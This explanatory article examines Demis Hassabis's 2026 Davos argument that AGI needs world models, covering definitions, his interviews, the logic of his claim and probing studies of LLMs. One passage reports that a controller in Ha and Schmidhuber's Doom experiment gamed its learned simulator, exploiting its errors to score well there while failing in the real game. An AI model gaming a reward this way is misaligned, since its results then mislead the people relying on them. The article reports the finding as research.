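# Demis Hassabis's Davos 2026 argument that language models need world models to reach AGI

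## What are language models, world models and AGI?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gave several interviews around the World Economic Forum in Davos. He argued that today's AI systems are still far from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means, roughly, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Among the missing pieces he named world models: learned models that predict how a situation will change, usually in response to an action. (In August 2026 he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.)

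He applied that standard mostly to large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers use the terms "language model", "AGI" and especially "world model" loosely, and his argument changes with the definitions used.

### How a language model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To make an LLM, developers split a huge body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. For example, given "The cup rolled off the table and", a half-trained network might put a probability of 20% on "broke", 15% on "fell" and almost nothing on "sang". If the text continues with "broke", the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that 20%, then moves on to the next token. Zhu (2026), in *An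 Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of these step-by-step probabilities. This training objective includes no explicit rules about cups or gravity. But written text is full of events, actions and their consequences, and Zhu thinks a network that learns to predict such text may come to represent some of what it describes.

Next-token prediction is the first stage of training. Developers then fine-tune the network on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward for success. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the general method. An agent acts under its current policy (the rule by which it chooses its next action) and collects rewards, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. For an LLM, the actions are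 the tokens it produces. The reward might come from a human rating or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Many LLMs also use tools. The model outputs a search query or a short program, other software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input.

A frontier model of 2026 is no longer purely a text predictor. Part of its training rewards answers that work, whether or not anyone has written them down, and its tools bring in outside information. Developers also train these models on images and video, which makes them multimodal. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that with enough multimodal data, a world model will form inside the network without anyone designing it. Hassabis's argument therefore has to hold for multimodal systems that use tools, and showing that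 text alone leaves something out would not be enough.

A model trained on video does not necessarily have a world model. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a generated clip in which a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, and the love seat then becomes a sofa. According to the article, this happens because video generators, like text models, predict what would most plausibly come next and keep no clearly defined model of the scene to update as they go.

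### Predicting the next state

In its technical sense a world model is a learned estimate of

P(next state | state, action)

that is, the probability of each possible next state of the world, given the present state and what the agent does. The state is a complete description of the situation. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from the company that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded, lists what that would include: every object, with its position, velocity and properties. The output is a set of probabilities because the same action can turn out in more than one way.

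Suppose a robot has to clear a spot on a table, and a ceramic cup stands on that spot, 3 cm from the edge. The robot can slide the cup along the edge, which is quick, or lift it to the middle of the table, which takes longer. Say that a cleared spot with the cup intact is worth 10 points and a broken cup costs 50, while sliding costs 1 point of effort and lifting costs 3. With made-up predictions, the comparison looks like this:

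| Action | Cup stands, spot clear | Cup falls and breaks | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide along the edge | 80% | 20% | 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 50 − 1 = −3.0 |
| Lift to the middle | 97% | 3% | 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 50 − 3 = 5.2 |

The robot should lift the cup. The world model supplies only the two columns of percentages, and the points come from the task. If the cup is plastic and a fall carries no penalty, the same percentages give 7.0 for sliding and 6.7 for lifting, so the robot should slide it. Oh considers this separation between the model and the task the main attraction of world models. Plain reinforcement learning ties what an agent learns to one task and one reward, whereas an agent with a model of how things behave can pursue a new goal without relearning the physics.

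A real cup is much harder. The roboticist Martial Hebert told Fortune (2026) that the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the physical contact with the cup make this "much more complex than just predicting the next word". A robot also never has the full state, only partial observations from cameras and sensors. Practical systems therefore either predict the next observation from the history of observations and actions, or compress that history into a short list of numbers (a "latent" representation) and predict how the numbers will change. Zhu treats both as world models. The second kind doesn't need to generate an image of the cup, as long as the numbers contain the information needed for the decision.

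The action is the easiest part of the formula to overlook. A model trained on video without recorded actions can learn what usually happens next, but Zhu points out that it averages over whatever behavior its data contain. People in home videos are careful with cups near edges, so a model trained on those videos might predict that a cup will be safe whatever the robot's arm is about to do. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express this distinction in the notation of causal inference in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* To choose between actions, an agent needs the distribution of futures when it *sets* the action, which can differ from the distribution of futures that tend to follow in the recorded data.

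### From one prediction to a plan

To predict a second step, the model takes its predicted state as the current state, along with another action. Researchers call a chain of such predictions a rollout. Planning means comparing rollouts and choosing the one with the best total score.

Looking further ahead can change the first move. Suppose the robot must next put a serving dish in the middle of the table. If it looks only one step ahead, lifting the cup to the middle still looks best. Looking two steps ahead shows that the cup would leave no room for the dish, so carrying it to a far corner is better, even though that takes more effort.

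The number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. With two options at each step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions, and real agents have far more than two options. Errors also accumulate. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step prediction is entirely right only about 60% of the time. The usual remedy for accumulating errors is to carry out only the first action of the best plan, observe the result, and plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control, and Zhu describes it as standard practice with learned models.

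People seem to handle the first problem through hierarchy. In Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks readers to imagine planning a vacation as an exact sequence of 800 million muscle activations. Humans instead plan with many models at different levels of detail, from booking a flight down to moving a finger. A model that predicts only the next fraction of a second, however accurately, doesn't cover most of this planning.

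### From Craik to Ha and Schmidhuber

The idea of a world model is older than AI: in 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head can try out alternatives there and pick the best before acting. According to Quanta Magazine's history of the idea, a program named SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a table in the late 1960s by consulting a hand-built model of them, but nobody could scale such models up to messier settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model". Interest returned once neural networks could learn the models from data. Russell, who is unimpressed by talk of a breakthrough, told Brodsky that AI has used world models since the 1950s.

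The modern use of the phrase "world model" owes much to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a controller paired with a learned predictive model as early as 1990, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the later paper mainly with new tools that made the approach work from raw pixels. The agent in *World Models* has three parts. A vision network compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers, z. A memory network with an internal state h predicts the next z from the current z, the action and h: P(z at the next step | action, z, h). A very small controller chooses actions from z and h. In the car-racing version, the controller had 867 parameters, while the vision and memory networks, which make up the world model, had nearly 4.8 million.

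Ha and Schmidhuber trained the two large networks on 10,000 episodes of random play. The racing game counts as solved at an average score of 900. A controller that received only the compressed current frame averaged 632 and wobbled on corners. When it also received the memory network's state, it averaged 906. It did this without planning, because that state already carried information about what was coming.

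Their second experiment used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs. They trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's predictions, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the real game. It survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 that counts as solving the task, although scores varied widely from run to run.

In the same experiment, the controller sometimes found ways of moving that stopped the imaginary monsters from ever firing. When the dream had almost no randomness, the controller survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the dream but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 achieved by random play. It had learned to exploit the model's errors. Making the dream more random, and therefore harder, largely fixed this, until the dream became too hard to learn from. Accuracy on ordinary play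 is evidently not enough when training rewards the controller for exploiting the model's mistakes.

### Three senses of "world model"

The 2018 paper contains three different things that people now call world models. In the racing game, the useful one was a representation inside a network. In Doom, it was a simulator that returned a next state for any action. The online version of the paper also let readers drive through the environment the model generated, a primitive explorable scene. Current systems often have one of these without the others.

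Oh calls a **hidden representation** an implicit world model. The network's internal activity captures regularities of its subject, but the network has no separate part that takes a state and an action as input. Researchers who claim that an LLM "has a world model" usually mean this kind. The best-known example is a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which researchers found signs of an internal representation of the board.

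Oh calls a simulator that can be queried an "explicit world model". It takes a situation and a candidate action and returns a predicted outcome, and it can do so repeatedly, as the cup example and the planning procedure require. The output may be a list of numbers that a human viewer can't interpret.

"World model" can mean a generator of explorable scenes. Google DeepMind's Genie produces an environment frame by frame as a user moves through it, and World Labs' Marble builds 3D scenes from text or pictures. World Labs classes Genie 3 as a "renderer", a model whose output is pixels for human eyes, and warns that buildings that look flawless from a drone may fall apart when a user tries to drive among them. World Labs sells tools for building 3D worlds, so it has a commercial interest in its view that simulation matters most, but its distinction between rendering and simulation is fair.

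World Labs' own scheme is slightly different and sorts models by what they output: renderers produce pixels, simulators produce states and planners produce actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) objects that one internal model could produce all three on request, so a taxonomy of outputs doesn't specify what the internal model is or how to build it. That objection seems right, and it is a reason to keep the hidden representation as a separate category.

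Other authors define world models differently. Yu and colleagues count at least six kinds of object called world models. They distinguish a narrow definition, in which a world model predicts the consequences of actions well enough to support decisions, from a broad one that includes anything that predicts or generates future states. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) adopts the narrow definition and holds that generating plausible future video is not enough on its own to qualify. A survey that shares Ha and Schmidhuber's title, *World Models* (2026), finds no universally accepted definition and favors separate names for predictive world models and generative world simulators.

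Evidence for one of these kinds of world model is little evidence for the others. Finding a representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello does not show that it can be used for planning, and a virtual street can look good even if its cars would not brake correctly. LLMs could have a world model in the sense of a hidden representation but lack one in the sense of a simulator.

### What counts as AGI

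AGI has no agreed definition either. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says this is because a formal definition would first need a formal definition of intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter in a newsletter from the education company deeplearning.ai, defines it as a system that can learn any mental task a typical human can. Brodsky requires learning and reasoning at or above human level across virtually any domain. Hassabis sets a higher standard, requiring every cognitive ability humans have, up to the greatest creativity. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a leading advocate of world models, dislikes the term because he considers human intelligence quite specialized.

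The definition of AGI affects how much there is to prove. If AGI means doing the mental work of a typical office, it is an open empirical question whether a system needs to be able to predict how a cup falls. If it means having every human cognitive ability, then it includes an everyday grasp of objects and space by definition, and the need for some kind of world model follows almost automatically. The open question is then whether an LLM can acquire one through ordinary training or needs a separate component.

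Because both terms are loose, the claim that AGI needs a world model also risks being true by definition. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese adaptation of an English-language article, Jiang (2026) reports a complaint from Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, that "world model" now means whatever present systems are bad at. In that sense, the claim means only that AGI needs whatever is missing. Mitchell does expect real gains from compressed models that a system can run forward, but she thinks general intelligence has many other components, including a system's knowledge of how uncertain its own predictions are. Jiang also reports that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that even people have a single world model. Tenenbaum thinks the mind switches between many, depending on the situation and the goal.

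## What did Hassabis say at Davos, and what does he mean by a world model?

Hassabis discussed world models at Davos in several interviews over a few days rather than in a single speech, usually for a minute or two and in reply to a question about something else. In one interview he called them essential for AGI, but in another he listed them among the things researchers will need if a different approach falls short. Some of the best-known press coverage also draws on an interview he gave in London before the Forum began.

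### The January interviews

The London interview is *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely* (2026), the first episode of CNBC's podcast The Tech Download, released on 15 January. The hosts were Arjun Kharpal and Steve Kovach, according to *Demis Hassabis* (2026) on Stellar Moments, a site that condenses long interviews.

In Davos the following week, Hassabis spoke with Emily Chang of Bloomberg and joined Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic, on a panel called "The Day After AGI". He recorded Big Technology Podcast's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026), which came out on 21 January, and gave an interview to Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources. He also had shorter conversations, including one about memory-chip shortages and other limits on how fast AI can grow, which Albergotti (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox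 of AI progress*.

The Big Technology interview is the best evidence of Hassabis's views, because Kantrowitz printed the whole conversation, lightly edited, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. The World Economic Forum published a transcript of the panel made with speech-recognition software. It has some errors, such as "36 sections" for "36 seconds", but the meaning is rarely in doubt.

The other two long interviews are less fully documented. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) summarizes the Bloomberg interview of 20 January and includes some direct quotations. Heath's *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind* introduces the Sources conversation. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis Thinks Ads in Chatbots Are a Bad Idea* (2026) appears to summarize the same conversation, since the topics match. Only the quoted phrases in these summaries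 are Hassabis's own words.

### The quotation about A and B

The harshest criticism of LLMs that the press attributed to Hassabis in January traces to the CNBC podcast. TelecomLive's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis may have just dropped ‘bombshell’* reported him as saying that ChatGPT's path to superintelligence "might be a dead end". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated the claim in *Sir Demis Hassabis becomes the latest to say that ChatGPT is a dead-end*, citing the Times of India.

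A widely repeated quotation has Hassabis saying that LLMs "don't really know why A leads to B" and only predict the next token. It appears in a Creati.ai article, *DeepMind CEO Challenges OpenAI's Strategy, Advocates for "World Models"* (2026). The quotation is unconfirmed. It doesn't appear in CNBC's description of the episode, the Stellar Moments summary or either of the Davos transcripts. The Creati.ai article is also careless in other ways. It dates the podcast to 19 January, four days late, and cites no study for its claim that hybrid systems beat pure LLMs by 20–30% on complex reasoning.

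Hassabis may well have said something like this, since he said similar things elsewhere. But the wording should not be relied on until someone checks it against the recording. CNBC itself described a milder view, in which current models lack reasoning, planning and continual learning, and world models "will likely converge with today's LLMs".

### The last minute of the panel

Most of the panel with Amodei was about jobs, geopolitics and the dangers of AI. World models came up only at the end, when the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, gave each speaker 15 seconds to say what would have changed in a year. Amodei named AI systems that build AI systems. Hassabis agreed, then added world models and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. Researchers will have to solve these, he said, "if self-improvement doesn't sort of deliver the goods on its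 own".

Self-improvement here means a loop in which AI models write the code and do the research for their successors. On this account, if the loop works, people might reach AGI without first solving world models themselves. AGI may still need a world model, but a self-improving system might build it.

Hassabis had already given reasons to doubt that the loop would be enough. He said it suits coding and mathematics because a machine can check the answers. A prediction about a new chemical compound may need a laboratory test, and in robotics the hardware limits the speed of each cycle. In some fields, closing the loop might itself require AGI. Robotics, where he expects the loop to have trouble, is also one of his main reasons for wanting world models.

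### From realistic video to planning

Hassabis gave his fullest account of a world model in the Big Technology interview. Kantrowitz asked why he had once named Nano Banana, Google's image generator, as a system close to AGI. Hassabis preferred to talk about Veo, Google's video generator. He said a model that can generate 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene is "sort of a model of the physical world". In his view, it has learned intuitive physics, the everyday grasp of how liquids and objects behave, and generating a scene is one way to show that understanding. He conceded that Veo's physics is not completely accurate and called it a step towards a world model, a system that can understand "the mechanics and the causality of the world".

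He thought a world model would be essential for AGI because it would let a system plan in the real world over long periods. People do this easily, as when someone spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years, but current systems make short-term plans "over one timescale". A robot also needs to plan, though over shorter periods. To complete a task, it should be able to imagine many trajectories from its current situation, known as rollouts, and choose between them.

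This account conflates a scene generator like Veo with the kind of simulator a robot would need to compare trajectories. Hassabis's standard, video accurate enough to be "satisfying to the human eye", suits only the generator. A viewer won't notice if a simulated cup lands two centimeters from where it should, but a robot relying on that simulation to catch the cup will miss.

Hassabis seems to know this. According to Stellar Moments, he told CNBC that video generation alone isn't enough and that he wants world models efficient enough for practical planning, which would mean they could run inside a robot's decision loop. Stellar Moments also quotes him saying in the Sources interview that an AI system has to understand the world "in a very predictive way in order to plan". His view is therefore closer to the technical definition than his remarks on Veo suggest. He presents Veo as evidence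 that networks can learn physics by watching, but not as a finished world model.

The degree example raises a different problem. Whether a degree leads to a better job depends on employers, wages and exams. Intuitive physics explains almost nothing about these, so a network trained on millions of hours of video of pouring water would be little help. Text contains a lot of information about degrees and careers. If a world model is whatever lets a system plan over ten years, it must cover institutions and economies as well as objects, and an LLM may already hold more of the relevant knowledge than a video model does. But if the term means a grasp of physical mechanics, Hassabis's best example of long-term planning doesn't illustrate what a world model does.

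Some of his other remarks favor the wide reading. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he argues that evolution, weathering and other processes have shaped living things, mountains and planetary orbits, and that whatever survives such a process should have a pattern that a system can learn and use for prediction. He makes an exception for problems that may have no pattern, such as factorizing large numbers. He told Kantrowitz that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, worked because only a small number of the possible shapes are stable. On this reading, a learned model of a cell would count as a world model, as would a model of how an economy responds to price changes.

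The Creati.ai article lists AlphaFold as a world model, which stretches the term too far. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. It doesn't take an action as input or predict a next state. In the Big Technology interview, Hassabis classed it as a hybrid system.

### Games and the hippocampus

Hassabis was working on simulations long before LLMs existed. He wrote his first AI program at about 11, to play Othello, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024). As a teenager he co-designed and programmed *Theme Park* (1994), a game in which players run an amusement park full of simulated visitors, who buy more drinks if the fries are saltier. He also wrote physics engines, which calculate how objects in a game move and collide.

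Programmers write a physics engine's rules of motion by hand, and liquids are especially hard. That difficulty explains much of Hassabis's excitement about video models, which learn an approximation of those rules from footage. He called Veo 3's grasp of intuitive physics "kind of mindblowing", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabi says world models are making progress*. In September 2025, he described Genie 3 as reverse engineering intuitive physics, in a conversation transcribed in The Singju Post's *Demis Hassabis on AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025).

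After working on games, Hassabis took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. In 2007, he and three colleagues published a study of people with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure best known for its role in memory. The researchers asked them to imagine new experiences, such as lying on a tropical beach. Most struggled to imagine a coherent place and, unlike healthy volunteers, described scattered fragments. The result suggested that remembering the past and imagining a new scene rely on some of the same brain processes.

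He still describes that work in terms of world models. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he called imagination a form of mental simulation, and said he had studied how people create rich spatial simulations of the world "in order for us to plan better". This is Kenneth Craik's old idea of a small-scale model in the head, and some evidence from patients supports it. That evidence makes a world model a natural thing for a neuroscientist to look for in a machine, but because it comes from human brains, it can't show that a machine must plan in the same way.

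A month before Davos, Hassabis explicitly connected world models to LLMs in a conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast. According to the summary in TeamDay's *Demis Hassabis* (2025), he called world models his longest-standing passion and spoke about what text fails to capture, such as the spatial and mechanical side of the world, which people seldom write down. So his emphasis on world models in January was not new, and he didn't invent it to compete with OpenAI, although some coverage implied that he did.

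### "And I mean all"

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI is a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". He was rejecting OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's suggestion that the world has more or less passed AGI already.

Hassabis says an AGI system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture of its own, not just solve an equation or prove an existing conjecture. In physics he wants a new theory on the level of Einstein's general relativity, and in art a new genre of the kind Picasso or Mozart created, not a pastiche of existing work. He then added physical intelligence, pointing to the elite athletes at Davos that week. TelecomLive's *AGI should lead to fresh understanding of how the world works* (2026) reported that he gave the Economic Times a similar account.

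Kantrowitz objected that a system able to do all this would count as superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done each of these things. He reserves the term for abilities beyond human brains, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His reply is partly fair, but no one person has done all of these things. A system that matched the best person in every field would exceed any human who has ever lived, so his definition of AGI covers much of what other people mean by superintelligence.

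Hassabis gave two forecasts that fit together less well than the press coverage suggests. One is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. On the panel, the moderator recalled that number from what Hassabis had said a year earlier, and Hassabis replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Stellar Moments reports the same 50% from the Bloomberg interview. The other forecast, which he gave on the panel and to Kantrowitz, is that AGI is five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036 counting from January 2026. If the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 50%, half of the probability falls before that window opens. It's probably best to read both forecasts as loose ways of saying "around 2030 or some years after".

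### The full list of missing abilities

In January Hassabis named at least eight things that present systems lack, and no single interview contains them all.

| Missing ability | What he thinks is lacking | Where he named it |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | A released model does not go on learning from use | Big Technology, panel, Bloomberg, Sources, CNBC |
| World models | Prediction of how the real world behaves, good enough to plan with | Big Technology, panel, Bloomberg, Sources, CNBC |
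| Reasoning and long-term planning | Plans over months or years, at several time scales | Big Technology, Bloomberg, Sources, CNBC |
| Invention | New hypotheses, theories and art forms | Big Technology, panel, Bloomberg, Sources |
| Memory | Storage of what matters instead of everything | Big Technology, Sources |
| Physical intelligence | Skilled control of a body | Big Technology, panel, Sources |
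| Consistency | Even performance, without odd weak spots | Bloomberg |
| Learning from few examples | New skills from a handful of cases | Fortune's report |

The last item comes from the Fortune article *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). Its list comes from what Kahn calls a Google-sponsored talk. The quotations closely match the Big Technology recording, but Kantrowitz's edited transcript does not include learning from few examples.

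Hassabis discusses continual learning at least as much as world models in these interviews. When someone tells a chatbot about their job, the information stays in the context window, the text the model can take in at one time, and the model's parameters don't change. Google had just released Personal Intelligence, a feature that draws on a user's own data, which Hassabis described as "baby steps". He wants the model itself to change over time. His laboratory achieved this in board games with AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, but he told Kantrowitz that it remains to be seen whether such methods will work in the messier real world.

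By consistency he means the end of what he calls jagged intelligence, where a system excels at one task and fails at another that looks no harder. He told Bloomberg that an agent that handles 95% of a task is not good enough, because a person still has to supervise it. By contrast, he considers physical intelligence fairly close. He estimated that a breakthrough was 18 months to two years away and named three obstacles: algorithms need too much data, robot hands fall well short of human ones, and data from the physical world is scarce.

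The eight items on his list overlap, so they are not eight separate inventions that somebody has to make. For example, the list includes both long-term planning and world models, which he wants because they would make long-term planning possible. His earlier lists divided up the missing abilities differently. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an interview from before Davos in which he named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and consistency. The quoted passage doesn't mention world models, but hierarchical planning is very close to what he now wants them for.

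### The argument step by step

Hassabis never set the argument out formally. Assembled mostly from the Big Technology interview, it goes like this:

1. AGI is a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have.
2. Humans can plan in the real world over long and very different stretches of time.
3. Planning of this kind requires a world model, a grasp of mechanics and causality that predicts where different courses of action would lead.
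4. Therefore AGI requires a world model.
5. Today's systems have no world model that is good enough. They plan over short periods, and even good video models only approximate physics.
6. Therefore today's systems are not AGI.
7. Scaling up existing methods will probably not supply everything that is missing, so AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs.
8. Therefore the final system will probably combine a large foundation model with something new.

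Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute if one accepts his definition. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which he supports with two examples, the degree and the robot, but no general argument. Whether step 3 is true depends a good deal on what "world model" means. If a hidden representation inside a network counts, step 3 is easy to accept, but step 5 becomes doubtful because an LLM might already have one. Step 5 looks stronger if a world model has to be a simulator that the system can query, but step 3 then needs a real defense.

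Step 6 covers only today's systems, so the argument needs step 7 to reach a conclusion about LLMs in general. Step 7 has little to do with world models in particular. When Kantrowitz asked about the limits of LLMs, Hassabis listed breakthroughs in continual learning, memory, more efficient context windows, and long-term reasoning and planning. He mentioned world models only later, in his answer about Veo, though he did include them among the breakthroughs in the Bloomberg and Sources interviews. Someone could therefore accept that AGI needs both a world model and a breakthrough, but think that ordinary training on video will produce the world model and that the breakthrough will come in another area.

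Reports of the CNBC interview also contain the argument that LLMs can't make true scientific breakthroughs because they lack a world model. In the two Davos transcripts, Hassabis treats invention as a separate gap and doesn't attribute it to the lack of a world model. The connection has some merit, since a physicist's thought experiment is a kind of simulation. But one of his examples of true invention is the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose discoveries about numbers didn't depend on understanding how physical things behave, so a model of the physical world can't be all he thinks is missing from machine creativity.

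### A key component or the only one

Hassabis is far more certain that AGI will need foundation models than that it will need anything else. He told Kantrowitz he was "sure" that they will be the key component of the final system. The only question for him is whether they are "a key component or the only component". He leans towards thinking that AGI will also need one or two more big innovations, but he prefaced that opinion with "if you were to push me".

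Hassabis sounded more evenly balanced when he spoke to Bloomberg. Stellar Moments reports that he put the chance that transformers alone will reach AGI at 50/50 and expected fewer than five further breakthroughs. In the Sources interview, he said that scaling existing technology could be enough, but that world models, reasoning, memory and continual learning might all be necessary, along with one or two advances that nobody has identified yet. Google DeepMind's division of effort reflects the same uncertainty. In the December podcast, which Versolexis' *The future of intelligence* transcribes, he said that about half the effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, and that he was betting both would be needed.

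The 50/50 estimate is about whether AGI needs a new kind of architecture, not whether a system that learns mainly from text needs a world model. These questions are separate because a world model could itself be a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, which developers can train on video as well as text.

The headlines that Hassabis considers LLMs a dead end are wrong. He rejected that description twice within a week, telling Kantrowitz that he doesn't share Yann LeCun's view that LLMs are a dead end and telling Bloomberg that the same claim about transformers is "clearly wrong".

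Fortune's report is more careful but still firmer than the transcripts. Kahn opened by writing that two experts at Davos, Hassabis and LeCun, had asserted that LLMs are "not a path to human-level intelligence". Those are Kahn's words, and they fit LeCun much better. Kahn quotes Hassabis as saying that today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI, but in Kantrowitz's transcript those words refer to something narrower, the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso. Kahn also wrote that Hassabis expects AGI to come from models not built exactly like today's. In the panel transcript, Hassabis says only that there "may be one or two missing ingredients".

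Hassabis's view that LLMs are vital and world models are the next big thing suits Google's commercial interests very well. He ran the laboratory that builds Gemini, Google's main competitor to ChatGPT, so he had a strong reason not to call LLMs a dead end. The same laboratory builds the world model Genie, and he told Kantrowitz that he personally spends time on world models, which he noted Anthropic does not make. These interests are a reason to check his argument closely, though he held most of it before Gemini existed.

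Hassabis seems to expect language models and world models to merge rather than compete. Google built Gemini to handle images and video from the start, and he told Kantrowitz that the plan is to "converge that all into one model". If the plan works, the world model he says AGI needs may be a later version of Gemini.

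## Do language models lack a world model?

Hassabis argues that today's systems have no world model good enough for AGI. Whether that is true of LLMs depends on what exactly they are supposed to lack, and critics who say that LLMs have no world model may be making any of three claims:

- An LLM represents no state of the world at all, and has only learned which words tend to follow which.
- An LLM represents the state of the world incoherently, so that it treats one and the same situation differently depending on how the situation came about.
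- An LLM represents the world well enough but can't plan with what it represents.

Researchers have taken up these claims in roughly that order since 2022, with different kinds of experiment.

### How a probe works

As a network processes its input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. These numbers have no labels to show what they represent. A probe is a separate, much smaller model trained to predict one particular fact from them.

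Suppose researchers want to find out whether a network that receives the moves of a board game keeps track of square E6, which may hold a black disc, a white disc or nothing. They run the network on many thousands of unfinished games and save the activations after the last move of each, say 512 numbers per game. A simple program works out what E6 holds in each game. Without changing the network, the researchers then train the probe to predict the content of E6 from the 512 numbers, and test it on games it wasn't trained on.

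A probe can be accurate even if the network hasn't computed the answer, because the probe might work it out itself from the record of moves that the activations also preserve. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters and count only the improvement over that probe's accuracy. They also prefer linear probes, because these can do little computing of their own. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum.

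The network might also contain the information without using it. To check, researchers edit the activations until the probe reads a different fact, such as a white disc on E6 instead of a black one. If the network's output changes to match the new fact, the network was using the information.

### The Othello experiments

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colors of many other discs, which keep changing.

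Researchers trained a small eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the training data didn't include the board, the rules or any information that E6 is next to E7. The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained one. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, about a quarter of all possible games.

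A small nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations to change a single disc and counted the mismatches between the network's top moves and the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, they found an average of 2.68 mismatches per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, which can't have appeared in the network's training data.

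Linear probes on this network, however, misread more than 20% of the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. The players alternate, so a black disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a single weighted sum can't recover its color. Once the researchers relabeled the discs this way, a linear probe read 99.6% of the squares correctly. They could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations.

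But Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of a game, the network often identified the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. When the board is nearly full, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. They suspect that the network uses such shortcuts while also computing the board.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. But Othello is a closed world of 64 squares, and all of these models were trained on its moves.

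### Places and dates in Llama 2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) studied Meta's Llama 2, an LLM with ordinary training. The researchers gave it the names of 39,585 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the largest, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in location. The figure was 86% for places in the United States but only 36% for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. A similar probe accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died, over a span of 3,000 years. Across these tests, the probes were more accurate on larger models.

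The probe could get such results even if the network stored only which country a town is in, because the probe could learn from its training labels where each country lies. It would then place every French town in the middle of France. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this only weak evidence that the model itself represents the geometry.

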